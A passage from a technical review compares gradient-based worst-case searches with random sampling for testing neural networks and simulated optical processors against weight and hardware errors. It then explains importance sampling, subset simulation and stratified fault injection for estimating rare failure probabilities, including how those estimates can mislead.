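Random errors held fixed during the search pose a similar risk. The optical searches used one fixed draw of small manufacturing errors, so Roy and colleagues tested the chosen settings with 20 new draws. In 116 of 120 models, the average error over the new draws was still at least as high as the worst of 200 random devices. In the other four it was lower, because the manufacturing errors mattered about as much as the settings. Searching on the average over eight draws did not help those four.

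Finally, the search has to target the quantity that matters to the user. For a simulated heat exchanger, Roy and colleagues first searched for the largest error across the whole predicted field. In 6 of 30 models, this search found a device with a smaller error in mean pressure than the worst of 1,000 random devices. When they searched for the largest error in mean pressure instead, they found a device with a larger error than all 1,000 random devices in every model.

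## How do the costs compare, and what have head-to-head tests found?

A gradient-based search usually takes far less computation than a large random test. In direct comparisons by Yan and colleagues and by Roy and colleagues, it also found a more damaging perturbation than random sampling did in every network tested. The computation saved depends on how many random runs the search replaces and how much tuning it needs.

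### Counting forward passes

A convenient unit of compute is one forward pass over the whole test set. Each random run takes one pass, so N runs take N passes.

A search step costs more because it also needs the gradient. In the forward pass, each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights. The backward pass does two multiplications of about the same size in each layer. One gives the sensitivity of the loss to the weights, and the other carries the sensitivity back to the layer before. A step therefore costs about three passes, and a search costs about

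3 × steps × restarts,

plus any tuning. A 30-step search from one starting point costs about 90 passes.

With the same amount of computation, a tester could make 90 random runs. The tester would have a 95% chance of seeing a failure only if it occurred in at least 3.3% of draws. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 draws, the chance would be about 9%.

| Test | Cost in passes | Stages that must run in order |
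|---|---|---|
| 300 random runs | 300 | 1 |
| 10,000 random runs | 10,000 | 1 |
| 30-step search, one start | 90 | 30 |
| 30-step search, eight starts | 720 | 30 |
| 100-step search, repeated five times to tune a constant | 1,500 | 500 |

A search takes much less computation if it uses only some of the images. Each bit-flip search by Stutz and colleagues, with 100 steps on 100 images, is equivalent to classifying 30,000 images, or 3.3 passes over their 9,000 test images. Running 80 such searches, each followed by a full measurement, would take only about 350 passes.

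Searches that use no gradients need one pass per trial, while gradient-based searches need three per step, but the gradient-free searches usually need many more trials. They also use less memory, since a backward pass requires storing the intermediate results of every layer. Yan and colleagues say their search needs about as much time and memory as training the network.

The last column of the table affects how long the tester waits. Random runs can all go at the same time, but the steps of a search have to run in order, because each gradient is calculated at the point the previous step reached. A tester can still run the restarts in parallel and divide each step's images among several processors.

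With 1,000 processors, a test of 100,000 random runs would take as long as 100 consecutive passes. A 30-step search on a single processor would take about as long, but the random test would use roughly 1,100 times as much computation.

### Six image classifiers

Yan and colleagues published the early comparison in July 2022 and reprinted its figures in December 2023. They allowed every weight in six image classifiers to move by at most 0.03 and looked for the lowest accuracy in three ways: 100,000 random runs, their PGD baseline search, and their own LWC search. The previous section describes both searches.

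| Network and images | Nominal accuracy (%) | Worst of 100,000 runs (%) | PGD (%) | LWC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST digits | 99.12 | 97.34 | 13.44 | 7.35 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31 | 60.12 | 10.00 | 4.27 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14 | 88.77 | 10.00 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 65.23 | 25.33 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75 | 43.98 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59 | 66.43 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

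On LeNet, none of 100,000 random runs lowered accuracy by as much as two points, while LWC found a perturbation that lowered it by almost 92. The worst result found by sampling was also a poor guide to which network was safer. LWC reduced the accuracy of both ImageNet classifiers to almost zero, but their worst sampled results differed by 22 points, so a tester who relied on sampling would have strongly preferred VGG-16.

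The sampled figures also depend on how the random errors are distributed within the cap. Both papers report the cap but not the distribution, so it is hard to tell why random errors lowered one network's accuracy by 2 points and another's by 40.

The times below are in minutes on Titan Xp graphics cards, which date from 2017. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Network and images | 100,000 runs | PGD | LWC | Sampling time ÷ LWC time | Random runs possible in LWC's time |
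|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST digits | 900 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 164 | 611 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 2,700 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 450 | 222 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5,400 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 270 | 370 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 14,400 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 240 | 417 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 231,000 | 1,980 | 2,880 | 80 | 1,247 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 313,800 | 2,530 | 3,820 | 82 | 1,217 |

LWC was 80 to 450 times as fast as sampling. Across all six networks, sampling took about 13 months of computing time in total, and the LWC searches took less than five days.

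These ratios depend heavily on the choice of 100,000 runs. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, 1,000 runs would take 2,310 minutes, which is less than LWC needed. Random testing can therefore be faster than a search, but in a similar amount of time, a search finds perturbations that random runs almost never produce.

Random testing for rare failures takes a lot of computing on large networks. Looking for a one-in-a-million failure requires 3 million runs. At 2.31 minutes per run for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, that would take about 13 years on one of these cards. A thousand cards could finish in five days, but the total amount of computing would be the same.

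Yan and colleagues also tested F-LWC, their faster search with signed steps, on the four smaller networks, and it took about half as long as LWC. It found accuracies of 11.31% for LeNet, 1.51% for ConvNet, 2.03% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.00% for ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, all far below the worst that Monte Carlo sampling found. LWC found a lower accuracy than F-LWC only for LeNet and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. According to the paper, F-LWC with larger steps can run about ten times as fast as LWC and still give a reasonable estimate.

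### Do the search times include tuning?

Tuning LWC's constant c takes several trials, each a complete gradient descent run. Neither paper specifies whether the reported times cover all the trials or only the last one.

The LeNet figures suggest that the reported times cover only one trial. If LWC's 5.5 minutes on LeNet covered one trial of 500 iterations, each iteration took 0.66 seconds. A random run took 0.54 seconds, so an iteration was equivalent to about 1.2 passes, already below the expected three. If the 5.5 minutes covered five trials, an iteration would have taken only a quarter as long as a pass, which seems too little unless each iteration used only a fraction of the images. Yan and colleagues also attribute LWC's extra time over PGD mainly to how long gradient descent takes to converge, and do not mention tuning there.

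The timings for the larger networks are harder to interpret. One iteration took the same time as 18.5 random runs for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the same time as 125 runs on ImageNet. This is probably because each iteration went through the training images, as the printed algorithm for F-LWC does. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, and computing gradients takes about three times as long per image as evaluation, so a gradient pass over the training set should take about as long as 77 validation passes. Several tuning trials could account for some of the remaining time.

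If so, the ImageNet searches could have taken about 70 minutes instead of 2,880 by using ten gradient steps over the validation images alone. But a search that updates the perturbation less often might find less damage.

If the published times cover one trial and tuning LWC takes five, sampling takes 16 to 90 times as long as LWC, instead of 80 to 450. If sampling also uses only 10,000 runs, the ratio falls to between 1.6 and 9. LWC is still faster, but only narrowly on ImageNet.

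### 120 simulated optical models

The tests on the six classifiers don't show whether sampling would do better with fewer variables or with the same budget as the search. Roy and colleagues tested both possibilities in October 2026 with their simulated optical processor, which has only 32 uncertain settings.

They trained 120 models, one for each combination of four tasks, six training methods and five random seeds. The tasks were to predict the pressure of a fluid seeping through a porous material, the vorticity of a flow, the pressure in a cavity with a moving lid, and the pressure and velocity in a heat exchanger. One training method kept all 32 settings at their centres and added only small manufacturing errors. The other five also varied the settings at random within their tolerances.

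The main comparison had three stages for each model:

1. Draw 1,000 random devices, each a combination of the 32 settings drawn uniformly from their tolerances.
2. Run several searches on 64 test samples and keep the device with the highest error.
3. On the remaining samples, divide the error of the searched device by the highest error among the random ones.

Every device of a given model had the same small manufacturing errors, so only the settings differed. The comparison slightly favours sampling because it takes the highest random error directly from the samples used for the final measurement, whereas the search had to choose its device using other samples.

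The searched device was worse than all 1,000 random devices in every model. Its error was 1.08 to 3.10 times that of the worst of the first 200 random devices, with a median of 1.79. Using all 1,000 closed only a small part of the gap, lowering the range to 1.06–2.71 and the median to 1.63.

Roy and colleagues then repeated the comparison with new manufacturing errors, as well as noise and rounding in the electronics. The searched settings gave 0.67 to 2.70 times the error of the worst of 200 random devices. In 116 of the 120 models, they gave at least as much error as the worst random device. The other four were all cavity models trained on a mixture of random and searched devices.

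#### Models that look safe in random tests

The relative gap was widest for many of the models trained with random settings. The table compares models trained with and without random settings, using the simplest version of each training method. The figures are errors in per cent, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Settings varied in training | Error with settings at their centres | Worst of 200 random devices | Searched device |
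|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porous flow | No | 1.58 | 7.58 | 10.7 |
| Porous flow | Yes | 2.46 | 2.95 | 5.96 |
| Vorticity | No | 10.6 | 36.7 | 49.5 |
| Vorticity | Yes | 14.4 | 15.0 | 26.1 |
| Cavity | No | 1.08 | 21.0 | 30.1 |
| Cavity | Yes | 0.925 | 1.38 | 3.04 |
| Heat exchanger | No | 0.243 | 3.55 | 4.82 |
| Heat exchanger | Yes | 0.351 | 0.438 | 1.18 |

Training with varied settings reduced the error on both random and searched devices, but it helped more on random ones. On the heat exchanger, it cut the worst random error by a factor of eight and the searched error by a factor of four. The resulting model looks very stable in a random test, where the worst of 200 devices has an error only 25% above the error at the centre, but the device found by search has 3.4 times the centre error.

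The same pattern appears across the 100 models trained on varied settings. For 97 of them, none of the 1,000 random devices had more than twice the error at the centre, but the search found a device with an error that high for 72 of the 100.

A search is less urgent for models trained without varied settings, because random testing already shows that they are fragile. The cavity models among them have an average error of 9.1% to 13.6% across random devices, so an engineer would probably reject them before running a search.

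### Equal budgets

The searches in this study used 16,256 evaluations per model, compared with 1,000 for random testing, so part of the gap could come from the extra evaluations. Roy and colleagues checked this by running several samplers with the same 16,256 evaluations on 24 models, one for each combination of task and training method.

One sampler drew devices uniformly, as before. Another used a Sobol' sequence, a set of points designed to fill a space more evenly than random draws. A third drew only random corners, as in the gradient-free searches described earlier. Like the search, each sampler picked its worst device using the 64 search samples.

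| Sampler | Searched error ÷ sampler's error, range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.21–2.26 | 1.53 |
| Sobol' | 1.19–2.16 | 1.50 |
| Random corners | 1.00–1.90 | 1.16 |

Spacing the points evenly made almost no difference, which is unsurprising in 32 dimensions. Splitting each setting's range at its centre divides the box into 4.3 billion regions, so even a perfectly even set of 16,256 points would have only one point for every 264,000 regions.

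Random corners did much better, and came within 10% of the searched error in 8 of the 24 models. On the heat exchanger, however, the searched error was still 1.52 to 1.90 times the error found by random corners for four of the six training methods. A fourth sampler, which alternated corners with uniform draws, did about as well as corners alone.

The budgets count forward evaluations but not gradient computation. Only 240 of the 16,256 evaluations included a backward pass, so counting each backward pass as two extra forward passes would raise the total by 3%.

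Roy and colleagues extended the uniform draws to 100,000 for one model per task. The errors below, in per cent, are for the 64 samples used in the search to select its device.

| Task | Worst of 1,000 | Worst of 10,000 | Worst of 100,000 | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porous flow | 3.03 | 3.27 | 3.41 | 5.41 |
| Vorticity | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.9 | 26.2 |
| Cavity | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.72 | 2.54 |
| Heat exchanger | 0.526 | 0.587 | 0.599 | 1.27 |

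Taking a hundred times as many random draws raised the worst error they found by 7% to 34%, but that was still only 47% to 68% of the error found by search. When the researchers measured the device selected by each method on new samples, the one found by search was 1.45 to 2.12 times as bad as the one found by random draws.

### How far 30 steps can go

One of the PGD runs, which started near the centre of every tolerance, found the most damaging device for about half of the 120 models, so most of the search budget was unnecessary for them. This run took 30 steps and needed 31 forward passes and 30 backward passes, which count as 91 passes under the cost model.

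It was especially effective for models exposed to varied settings during training. On three of the four tasks, it reached 97% to 100% of the highest error that any method found, averaged over seeds. The worst of 1,000 random devices reached 42% to 71% of that error and took about 11 times as much computation.

The short run was less reliable elsewhere. No method dominated on the cavity task, and coordinate ascent was strongest for the models not trained on varied settings. Roy and colleagues therefore suggest the short run as a first check that takes little compute, rather than as a complete test.

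A tester without gradients can still find worse cases than random sampling does. In every model, random corners, coordinate ascent and CMA-ES together found a device with 1.04 to 2.37 times the error of the worst of 1,000 random devices. However, they used about 6,000 evaluations, so the budgets were not equal.

### Where sampling came close

For models that were not trained on varied settings, sampling random corners worked about as well as the search. With the same budget, the highest error the search found was 1.00 to 1.03 times the highest error among the random corners. The most damaging devices for these models lie at or near corners, so a sampler that tries only corners has a good chance of finding one that is about as damaging.

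This advantage reversed when Roy and colleagues moved four trained models to a more detailed simulation of the optical components, where corners were worse than uniform draws at finding large errors. The error found by search was 1.26 to 1.63 times the error at the worst corner and 1.12 to 1.42 times the error at the worst uniform draw. A tester who can only use sampling should probably try both.

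Sampling also does better when all four layers share the same eight settings, as in the earlier test of correlated errors. In that case, the error found by search was 1.07 to 1.44 times the highest error among 200 random devices. Eight settings have only 256 corners, or combinations of extreme values, so the researchers tested them all. In 6 of 18 models, one of those corners was the worst device found by any method. In an intermediate case with 26 independent settings, where the layers shared only the properties of their light modulators, the ratio was 1.16 to 2.51.

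Narrow tolerances shrink the gap too. Roy and colleagues scaled all the tolerances together for nine models. At a quarter of the normal width, the error found by search was at most 1.31 times the worst error among 200 random devices. At twice the normal width, it was 1.66 to 2.94 times as large. Over that range, the error found by search grew by a factor of 2.6 to 8.1, while the average error of random devices grew by a factor of at most 1.75. The average alone therefore understates how much damage looser tolerances can do.

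When Yan and colleagues reduced the cap on weight perturbations from 0.03 to 0.003, the lowest accuracy they found for ConvNet was 82.01%, against 86.47% without perturbation. If that is close to the true worst case, random testing can't overstate worst-case accuracy by much more than four points. A similar result required a cap of 0.005 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.009 for LeNet. According to the paper, enforcing such tight caps with write-verify would take an extremely long time.

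In one case, sampling found a worse device than the search did, because the search had maximized a different measure of error. Much of the error it found was a constant added to the pressure everywhere, which has no physical meaning in a closed cavity. With this offset removed, the searched device still had a larger error than all 1,000 random devices in 29 of 30 cavity models, and 0.96 times the highest random error in the other. Roy and colleagues ran a short new search for the corrected error on six other cavity models, and it widened the gap between the searched and random devices in all six.

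### Limits of the optical study

Roy and colleagues simulated all the hardware in the optical study, using representative tolerances rather than measurements of a particular product. They do not specify how a real processor would provide the 576 separate optical paths that each layer needs.

The gap persisted when the simulation was changed. Some models were retrained with a more detailed description of the optics, and the error found by search was then 1.33 to 2.42 times the highest error among 200 random devices. With a different description of how neighbouring pixels interfere, the ratio was 1.21 to 3.03. Both checks still depend on idealised optics.

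The models are small by current standards. The main experiments and the heat-exchanger experiments together took about 11 GPU-hours. The random runs on the six classifiers took more than a GPU-year, though on much older cards. The equal-budget test used only one seed, so it covers 24 of the 120 models. The test with 100,000 draws covers four.

The true worst case could also be well above the worst one found by the search. Roy and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the error for two of the porous-flow models. When they shrank the tolerances to 0.5% of their normal width, the bound was at most 9% above the highest error found. At full width, the bound was more than 600 million times the highest error found there, which is too loose to be useful in practice.

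### From 32 settings to millions of weights

In the optical study, the error found by search was at most about three times the worst error found by sampling, whereas searches on image classifiers reduced accuracy almost to zero. The studies differ in their tasks and measures, but they also differ in the number of variables, and by the linear argument the gap between search and sampling should grow with that number.

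In a pilot study that connects the two cases, Roy and colleagues treated the small manufacturing errors of individual pixels as a tolerance set with 2.88 million variables. Twenty random draws raised a model's error from 2.01% to at most 2.10%, while a gradient search over the same variables raised it to 48.9%.

Twenty draws are very few, and the pilot's early simulator had flaws that the researchers later fixed. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain by too few draws. Roy and colleagues do not regard the 48.9% as a realistic risk, because they do not consider a coordinated change to millions of pixels a physical tolerance. They would describe such errors statistically instead. The same objection applies to the classifier results, because that search also coordinated changes across a whole network.

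### Language models

The cost model also applies to language models, but memory becomes a bigger obstacle. For a model with seven billion parameters, the gradient takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and the perturbation takes another 14. A random run needs no gradient, and the tester can regenerate its perturbation from a recorded seed instead of storing it.

The guided search by Cendra and colleagues, covered earlier, gives some idea of how much computation guidance could save, although it looked for perturbations that improve the score. It used no gradients, so each trial took about as much computation as a random draw, and it beat random sampling on selection scores with a fifth of the evaluations. A search for harmful perturbations could save more or less, since they may be easier or harder to find than helpful ones.

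## Can rare failures be measured with fewer runs?

A search can find a perturbation that ruins a network, but it doesn't measure how probable such a failure is. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) note the same limit in attacks on images in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*. A successful attack doesn't show whether the failure is isolated or belongs to a large set, and it doesn't account for the distribution of the noise.

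Measuring the probability of a one-in-a-million failure to within 10% takes about 100 million random runs. Engineers who study buildings and aircraft face the same problem, and have developed methods that deliberately produce failures more often than chance would, then correct the estimate for this. A few hundred runs can replace 100 million if they sample the right places, but a bad choice of where to sample can give an estimate that is far too low yet appears precise.

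### Importance sampling

Let f(d) be the probability density of a perturbation d under the perturbation law, and let I(d) be 1 if the network fails under d and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is

p = ∫ I(d) f(d) dd.

Multiplying and dividing by another density q gives

p = ∫ I(d) [f(d)/q(d)] q(d) dd,

which is the average of I(d) f(d)/q(d) when d comes from q instead of f. The tester can therefore draw N perturbations from q and calculate

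p̂ = (1/N) Σ I(dᵢ) f(dᵢ)/q(dᵢ).

The ratio f/q is usually called the importance weight, but "correction factor" avoids confusion with the network's own weights. If q produces a certain failure 1,000 times as often as f does, that failure counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as q can produce every failure that f can.

Suppose, for example, that a network fails exactly when three particular bits flip together, and each bit flips independently with probability 1%. The failure probability is 0.01³, or one in a million. A tester who has found these bits by search can flip each of them with probability 50% and leave every other bit at 1%. Each of the three flips is then 50 times too common, so each failure is weighted by 1/50³, or 0.000008, to correct for this. One run in eight fails, so the average weight over all runs is again one in a million, and about 700 runs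 are enough to estimate it with a relative error of 10%.

The ideal q would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original distribution. Renganathan and Booth (2026) prove in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* that every correction factor would then equal p, so a single run would give the exact answer. Writing down this density requires already knowing p, but it is a useful target. Renganathan and Booth also warn that a poor q can give a less precise estimate than plain sampling.

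### Shifting the draws to the nearest failure point

For analogue errors, the tester can move the centre of the distribution. Take the linear case from earlier, but draw each weight's error from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The change in loss, g·d, then follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ‖g‖₂. If the network fails when the loss rises by at least s, the threshold is β = s/(σ‖g‖₂) standard deviations away and

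p = Φ(−β),

where Φ(−β) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below −β.

The density of a bell curve is highest at its centre, so the most probable failure is the one closest to the unperturbed weights. Reliability engineers call it the design point. In the linear case it is

d* = βσg/‖g‖₂.

The nearest failure point moves each weight in proportion to its sensitivity, unlike the worst perturbation in a box. In the toy "cat" classifier, it lowers the first weight by 0.0082 and the second by 0.0098, which brings the total from 0.02 to zero. With errors of standard deviation 0.01, β is 1.28 and p is 10%.

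The tester now draws errors from the same bell curve, centred on d* instead of zero, and about half the runs fail. If a run raises the loss by z standard deviations, its correction factor is exp(β²/2 − βz). For β = 4.75, a run that fails right at the threshold counts as 0.0000126 of a failure, and a more severe failure counts for less.

For N shifted runs, the square of the relative error is

[exp(β²)Φ(−2β)/Φ(−β)² − 1]/N.

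At β = 4.75, where p is about one in a million, the bracketed term is 5.4, so about 540 shifted runs give a relative error of 10%.

| Failure probability | β | Shifted runs for a 10% error | Plain runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 350 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 540 | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 690 | 100 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 7.03 | 810 | 100 trillion |

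The formula does not depend on the number of weights. With a million equally important weights and β = 4.75, the shift moves each weight by less than 0.5% of its standard deviation. The shift's total length is 4.75σ, while a typical random perturbation has a length of about 1,000σ. This small shift raises the probability of failure from one in a million to one half because the changes to the individual weights all change the loss in the same direction.

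PGD can search for the nearest failure point if it penalises the length of the perturbation instead of clipping each weight. An imperfect search means more runs but doesn't bias the estimate. If the search goes in the right direction but stops at 3 standard deviations instead of 4.75, the tester needs about 3,500 runs instead of 540.

The first-order reliability method also gives a quick estimate from the distance β alone, without sampling. It treats the failure boundary as flat and estimates the failure probability as Φ(−β). Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, warn that such approximations can be inaccurate when there are many variables, a strongly nonlinear boundary or several design points.

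Shifting a uniform distribution pushes some draws outside the tolerance and leaves part of the allowed range uncovered. Tit and colleagues draw normally distributed variables and convert each one into a uniform value, so a tester can avoid this problem by applying the shift before the conversion.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation doesn't need to know in advance where the failures are. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed it for buildings and bridges in earthquakes, and Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, gives an introduction. It reaches a rare failure through a chain of more common events, each contained in the one before. If F₁ is a mild loss of accuracy, F₂ a worse one and F₆ the failure itself, then

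p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F₆ given F₅).

With six factors of 0.1, p is one in a million. For a neural network, the procedure would be:

1. Make 1,000 plain runs and sort them by damage.
2. Set the first threshold so that the worst 100 runs exceed it. The first factor is then 0.1 by construction.
3. Start from each of those 100 perturbations and generate nine more that also exceed the threshold, which gives 1,000 again.
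4. Set the next threshold so that the worst 100 of these exceed it, and return to step 3.
5. Stop when at least a tenth of the runs exceed the real failure threshold. Multiply that share by 0.1 for each earlier level.

Six levels of 1,000 perturbations take 5,500 runs, because each level after the first reuses 100 perturbations. The factor of 0.1 is conventional. Zuev, Beck and colleagues found that any value from 0.1 to 0.3 is about equally efficient in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011).

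#### Sampling inside a level

Step 3 is the hard part. The new perturbations must follow the original law, restricted to those that exceed the current threshold. Drawing from the law and discarding the rest would be as slow as plain sampling. Instead, each starting point begins a Markov chain, a sequence in which each perturbation is a random modification of the last:

1. Add a small random change to each weight's error.
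2. Keep each change with a probability equal to the law's density at the new value divided by its density at the old one, or always if that ratio is above 1. Any weight whose change fails this test keeps its old error.
3. Run the network with the result. If the damage still exceeds the level's threshold, this perturbation is the next in the chain. Otherwise, stay at the current one and count it again.

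Step 2 keeps the errors consistent with the law, and step 3 keeps the chain inside the level. The starting points already have the right distribution, so the chain needs no warm-up period.

The original Metropolis algorithm, which this version builds on, accepts or rejects the proposed changes to all the weights together. With many weights, it tends to reject them, so the chain consists largely of repeated samples. This version avoids the problem by testing each weight's change separately.

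Successive perturbations resemble each other, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent draws. A small change to a perturbation produces a near-copy. A large change often brings the damage below the threshold, in which case the sampler rejects it and repeats the previous perturbation.

If the runs were independent, each level would have a squared relative error of 0.9/100, and six levels would give a total relative error of √0.054, or 23%. Correlation between the runs makes the error larger. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 30,000 runs even without correlation, far more than the 540 shifted runs but far fewer than 100 million.

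#### A measure of damage that changes gradually

The thresholds should be set on a quantity that shows how close each run is to failure. If a network's accuracy stays flat and then collapses, as in an earlier example, nearly all of its runs would tie when ranked by accuracy. Their losses would still differ, so a tester should usually set the intermediate thresholds on loss or margin and check accuracy only at the end.

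Gradients can also steer each change in the chains, as Tit and colleagues do in a smooth version of the level-by-level method. They perturb images, but the same procedure should work for weights. On a linear model with known failure probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹², the steered chains were more accurate for the same amount of computation, especially in the rarer case.

The difference was larger on real classifiers. For one digit classifier, an earlier method without gradients needed at least 500 rounds of changes per level to match the value the steered version reached with ten. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the earlier method estimated a failure probability of zero even at its largest settings, which on its own would have misled a tester into thinking the network was perfectly safe.

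### Fault injection by groups

Stratified sampling divides the possible faults into groups, tests each group separately and weights the results by group size. It saves runs when the tester can predict which groups have uncertain outcomes. Suppose 90% of faults never cause a failure and the other 10% cause one half the time. Testing only the second group gives the same precision as sampling from all faults, with a nineteenth of the runs, provided the first group really is harmless.

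*TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) applies stratified sampling to single-bit errors in 32-bit floating-point numbers. The damage depends on the stored value as well as the bit's position. For example, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸ but turns 2.0 into zero. For each layer and bit position, the method groups stored values into ranges within which the flip changes values by similar amounts. It then tests more faults in ranges that contain many values or have uncertain effects. The overall failure rate is estimated as ΣWₖp̂ₖ, where Wₖ is the share of values in range k and p̂ₖ is the failure rate measured in that range.

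The comparison below shows how many faults *TreeFI* and a standard statistical method inject into weights. The standard method already adjusts its sample to each layer and bit position.

| Network | Part tested | Standard method | *TreeFI* | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | All layers | 753,050 | 79,426 | 9.5 times |
| RepVGG-A0 | 10 layers | 1,108,540 | 62,063 | 17.9 times |
| DeiT-Tiny | 6 layers | 310,446 | 48,465 | 6.4 times |

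The time fell by similar factors, from 34 hours to under two hours for RepVGG-A0. The paper's headline 72.1-fold reduction is for errors in activations, the intermediate values that a network computes for each input. Grouping weights gives a smaller reduction because they vary less than activations do.

*TreeFI* does not measure one-in-a-million failures, however. It aims for a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence, so it could not distinguish a true rate of one in a million from one in 1,000. It also counts a failure when one flipped bit changes the network's answer for one image, a much smaller event than a collapse in accuracy across the test set.

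Grouping faults can also produce inaccurate estimates. The method predicts a fault's importance from how much the fault changes a value, without running the network. Bires and colleagues checked the estimates for activation errors in ResNet8 against an exhaustive test. Of 88 combinations of settings, 28 missed the one-point target, mainly those that concentrated the tests too heavily on a few ranges.

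### An extreme case in weight space

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use importance sampling on the weights to estimate the probability that random initial weights behave like a particular trained network, rather than the probability of a failure. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, their estimate is one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

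One method estimates the volume of the region around the trained weights where the network behaves similarly. It picks random directions and measures how far each can go before the behaviour changes noticeably. If that distance is r and there are n weights, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ. With a million weights, a direction that extends just 1% further than another adds about 10^4,321 times as much to the average, so a few extremely rare directions contain nearly all the volume. A random sample almost always misses them, so the plain average, though unbiased, is almost always millions of orders of magnitude too small.

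Scherlis and Belrose improve on plain Monte Carlo sampling by sampling flat directions more often. They identify these directions from the average squared gradient of each weight, which the common training algorithm Adam tracks. Their estimates were much higher than those from plain sampling, and more plain samples could not plausibly have closed the gap. But in a test with 3,000 samples on a network of only 4,810 weights, one sample made up almost all of the total.

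Scherlis and Belrose treat their results as lower bounds because of Markov's inequality. An unbiased, non-negative estimate has at most a 10% chance of being at least ten times the true value, and at most a 1% chance of being at least 100 times the true value. No similar bound limits how far it can fall below the true value. They say it remains unclear how close their estimates are to the true volume.

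The inequality also applies to an importance-sampling estimate of a failure probability, so a badly behaved estimate will usually be too low and make the network look safer than it is. The volume problem is much harder than the linear failure example, though, because a volume depends on every direction at once. In the linear example, failure depends on only one direction, and the correction factors for all the others cancel.

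### How a precise estimate can be wrong

A small change in the noise can destroy that cancellation. Suppose a tester raises the noise on each of a million weights by 1% to get more failures, and corrects for the change afterwards. The correction factor is a product of a million slightly variable terms, and it multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 10^84.

A small error in the shift can also greatly increase the number of runs needed. Suppose the search for the nearest failure point finds the harmful direction but also moves each of the million weights by 0.005σ in a way that doesn't affect the loss. Together, these extra movements form a shift of length 5σ. A typical correction factor is then about 270,000 times too small, and the estimate is correct on average only because of a few enormous factors that the tester will almost never draw. The number of runs needed for a 10% error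 rises from 540 to about 46 trillion, far more than plain sampling needs.

Testers should therefore report how much of the total comes from the largest correction factor, because one run out of 1,000 can supply most of the estimate.

#### Several failure regions

This diagnostic cannot detect failures in regions the sample never reached. If curvature makes the opposite perturbation, −d*, as harmful as d*, the true failure probability is two in a million. A run centred on d* has a probability of about 10⁻²¹ of reaching the other region, so 540 runs will give an estimate of one in a million with a reported relative error of 10%, and every correction factor will look normal.

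Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, show this happening in a simulation of two masses on springs, with 100 random variables. The system has two separate failure regions, one about three times as probable as the other. They ran 100 repetitions of a common adaptive method that keeps refitting q to favour draws closer to failure. The estimates averaged 7.94 in a million and varied by only 6%, but ten million plain runs gave 24.8 in a million. The repetitions shared the same fault, so their agreement did not show that the estimate was right.

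The paper's own method looks for regions one at a time. When it finds a new point, it checks the midpoint between that point and one it already has. If the midpoint is safer than both, the two points probably belong to different regions. Its estimates of p averaged 22 in a million with a spread of 12%, using about 18,700 runs on average. It will also almost certainly underestimate p if there are more regions than its preset maximum.

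Earlier bit-flip searches gave very different results depending on the goal, so a single search is unlikely to find every failure region. A tester can run the search from many starting points and with different goals, then centre a share of the draws on each distinct failure. The density q in the correction factor must then be the density of the whole mixture.

Renganathan and Booth also keep some draws from the original distribution in the mixture, so that sampling still covers the rest of the space. If a tenth of the draws come from the original distribution, no correction factor can exceed 10. This limits how much a missed region can distort the estimate but doesn't make a rare region easy to find. Out of 10,000 draws, the 1,000 from the original distribution would have only a 1% chance of hitting a region with a probability of one in 100,000. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based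 Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, instead add a distribution with a heavier tail, which explores more distant perturbations.

### Checking against plain runs

Plain Monte Carlo is too slow at the rare threshold, but testers can use it to check the faster method at a milder one. Zuev notes that engineers often use it this way because it is robust. A tester might choose a loss of accuracy that occurs about once in 1,000 draws and estimate its probability to within 10% with 100,000 plain runs. The faster method should give a similar estimate when run with the same settings it will use for the rare failure. Subset simulation passes through such a threshold anyway, at the end of its third level.

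Robjanghvad and Youwai (2026), in *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator*, compared plain sampling, the first-order method and importance sampling for the collapse of soil slopes. The three methods gave consistent results down to a probability of one in 1,000.

Even if the adaptive method agrees with plain sampling at a mild threshold, it may not at a severe one. In another of Kinnear and DiazDelaO's examples, failure occurs if one variable reaches 4 standard deviations or a second reaches 5. The first route accounts for about 99% of failures, but the second looks more dangerous until the samples are close to failure. In the version with 100 variables, plain sampling put the failure probability at 31.8 in a million, but the adaptive method's estimates averaged 0.27 in a million, almost exactly the probability of the second route alone.

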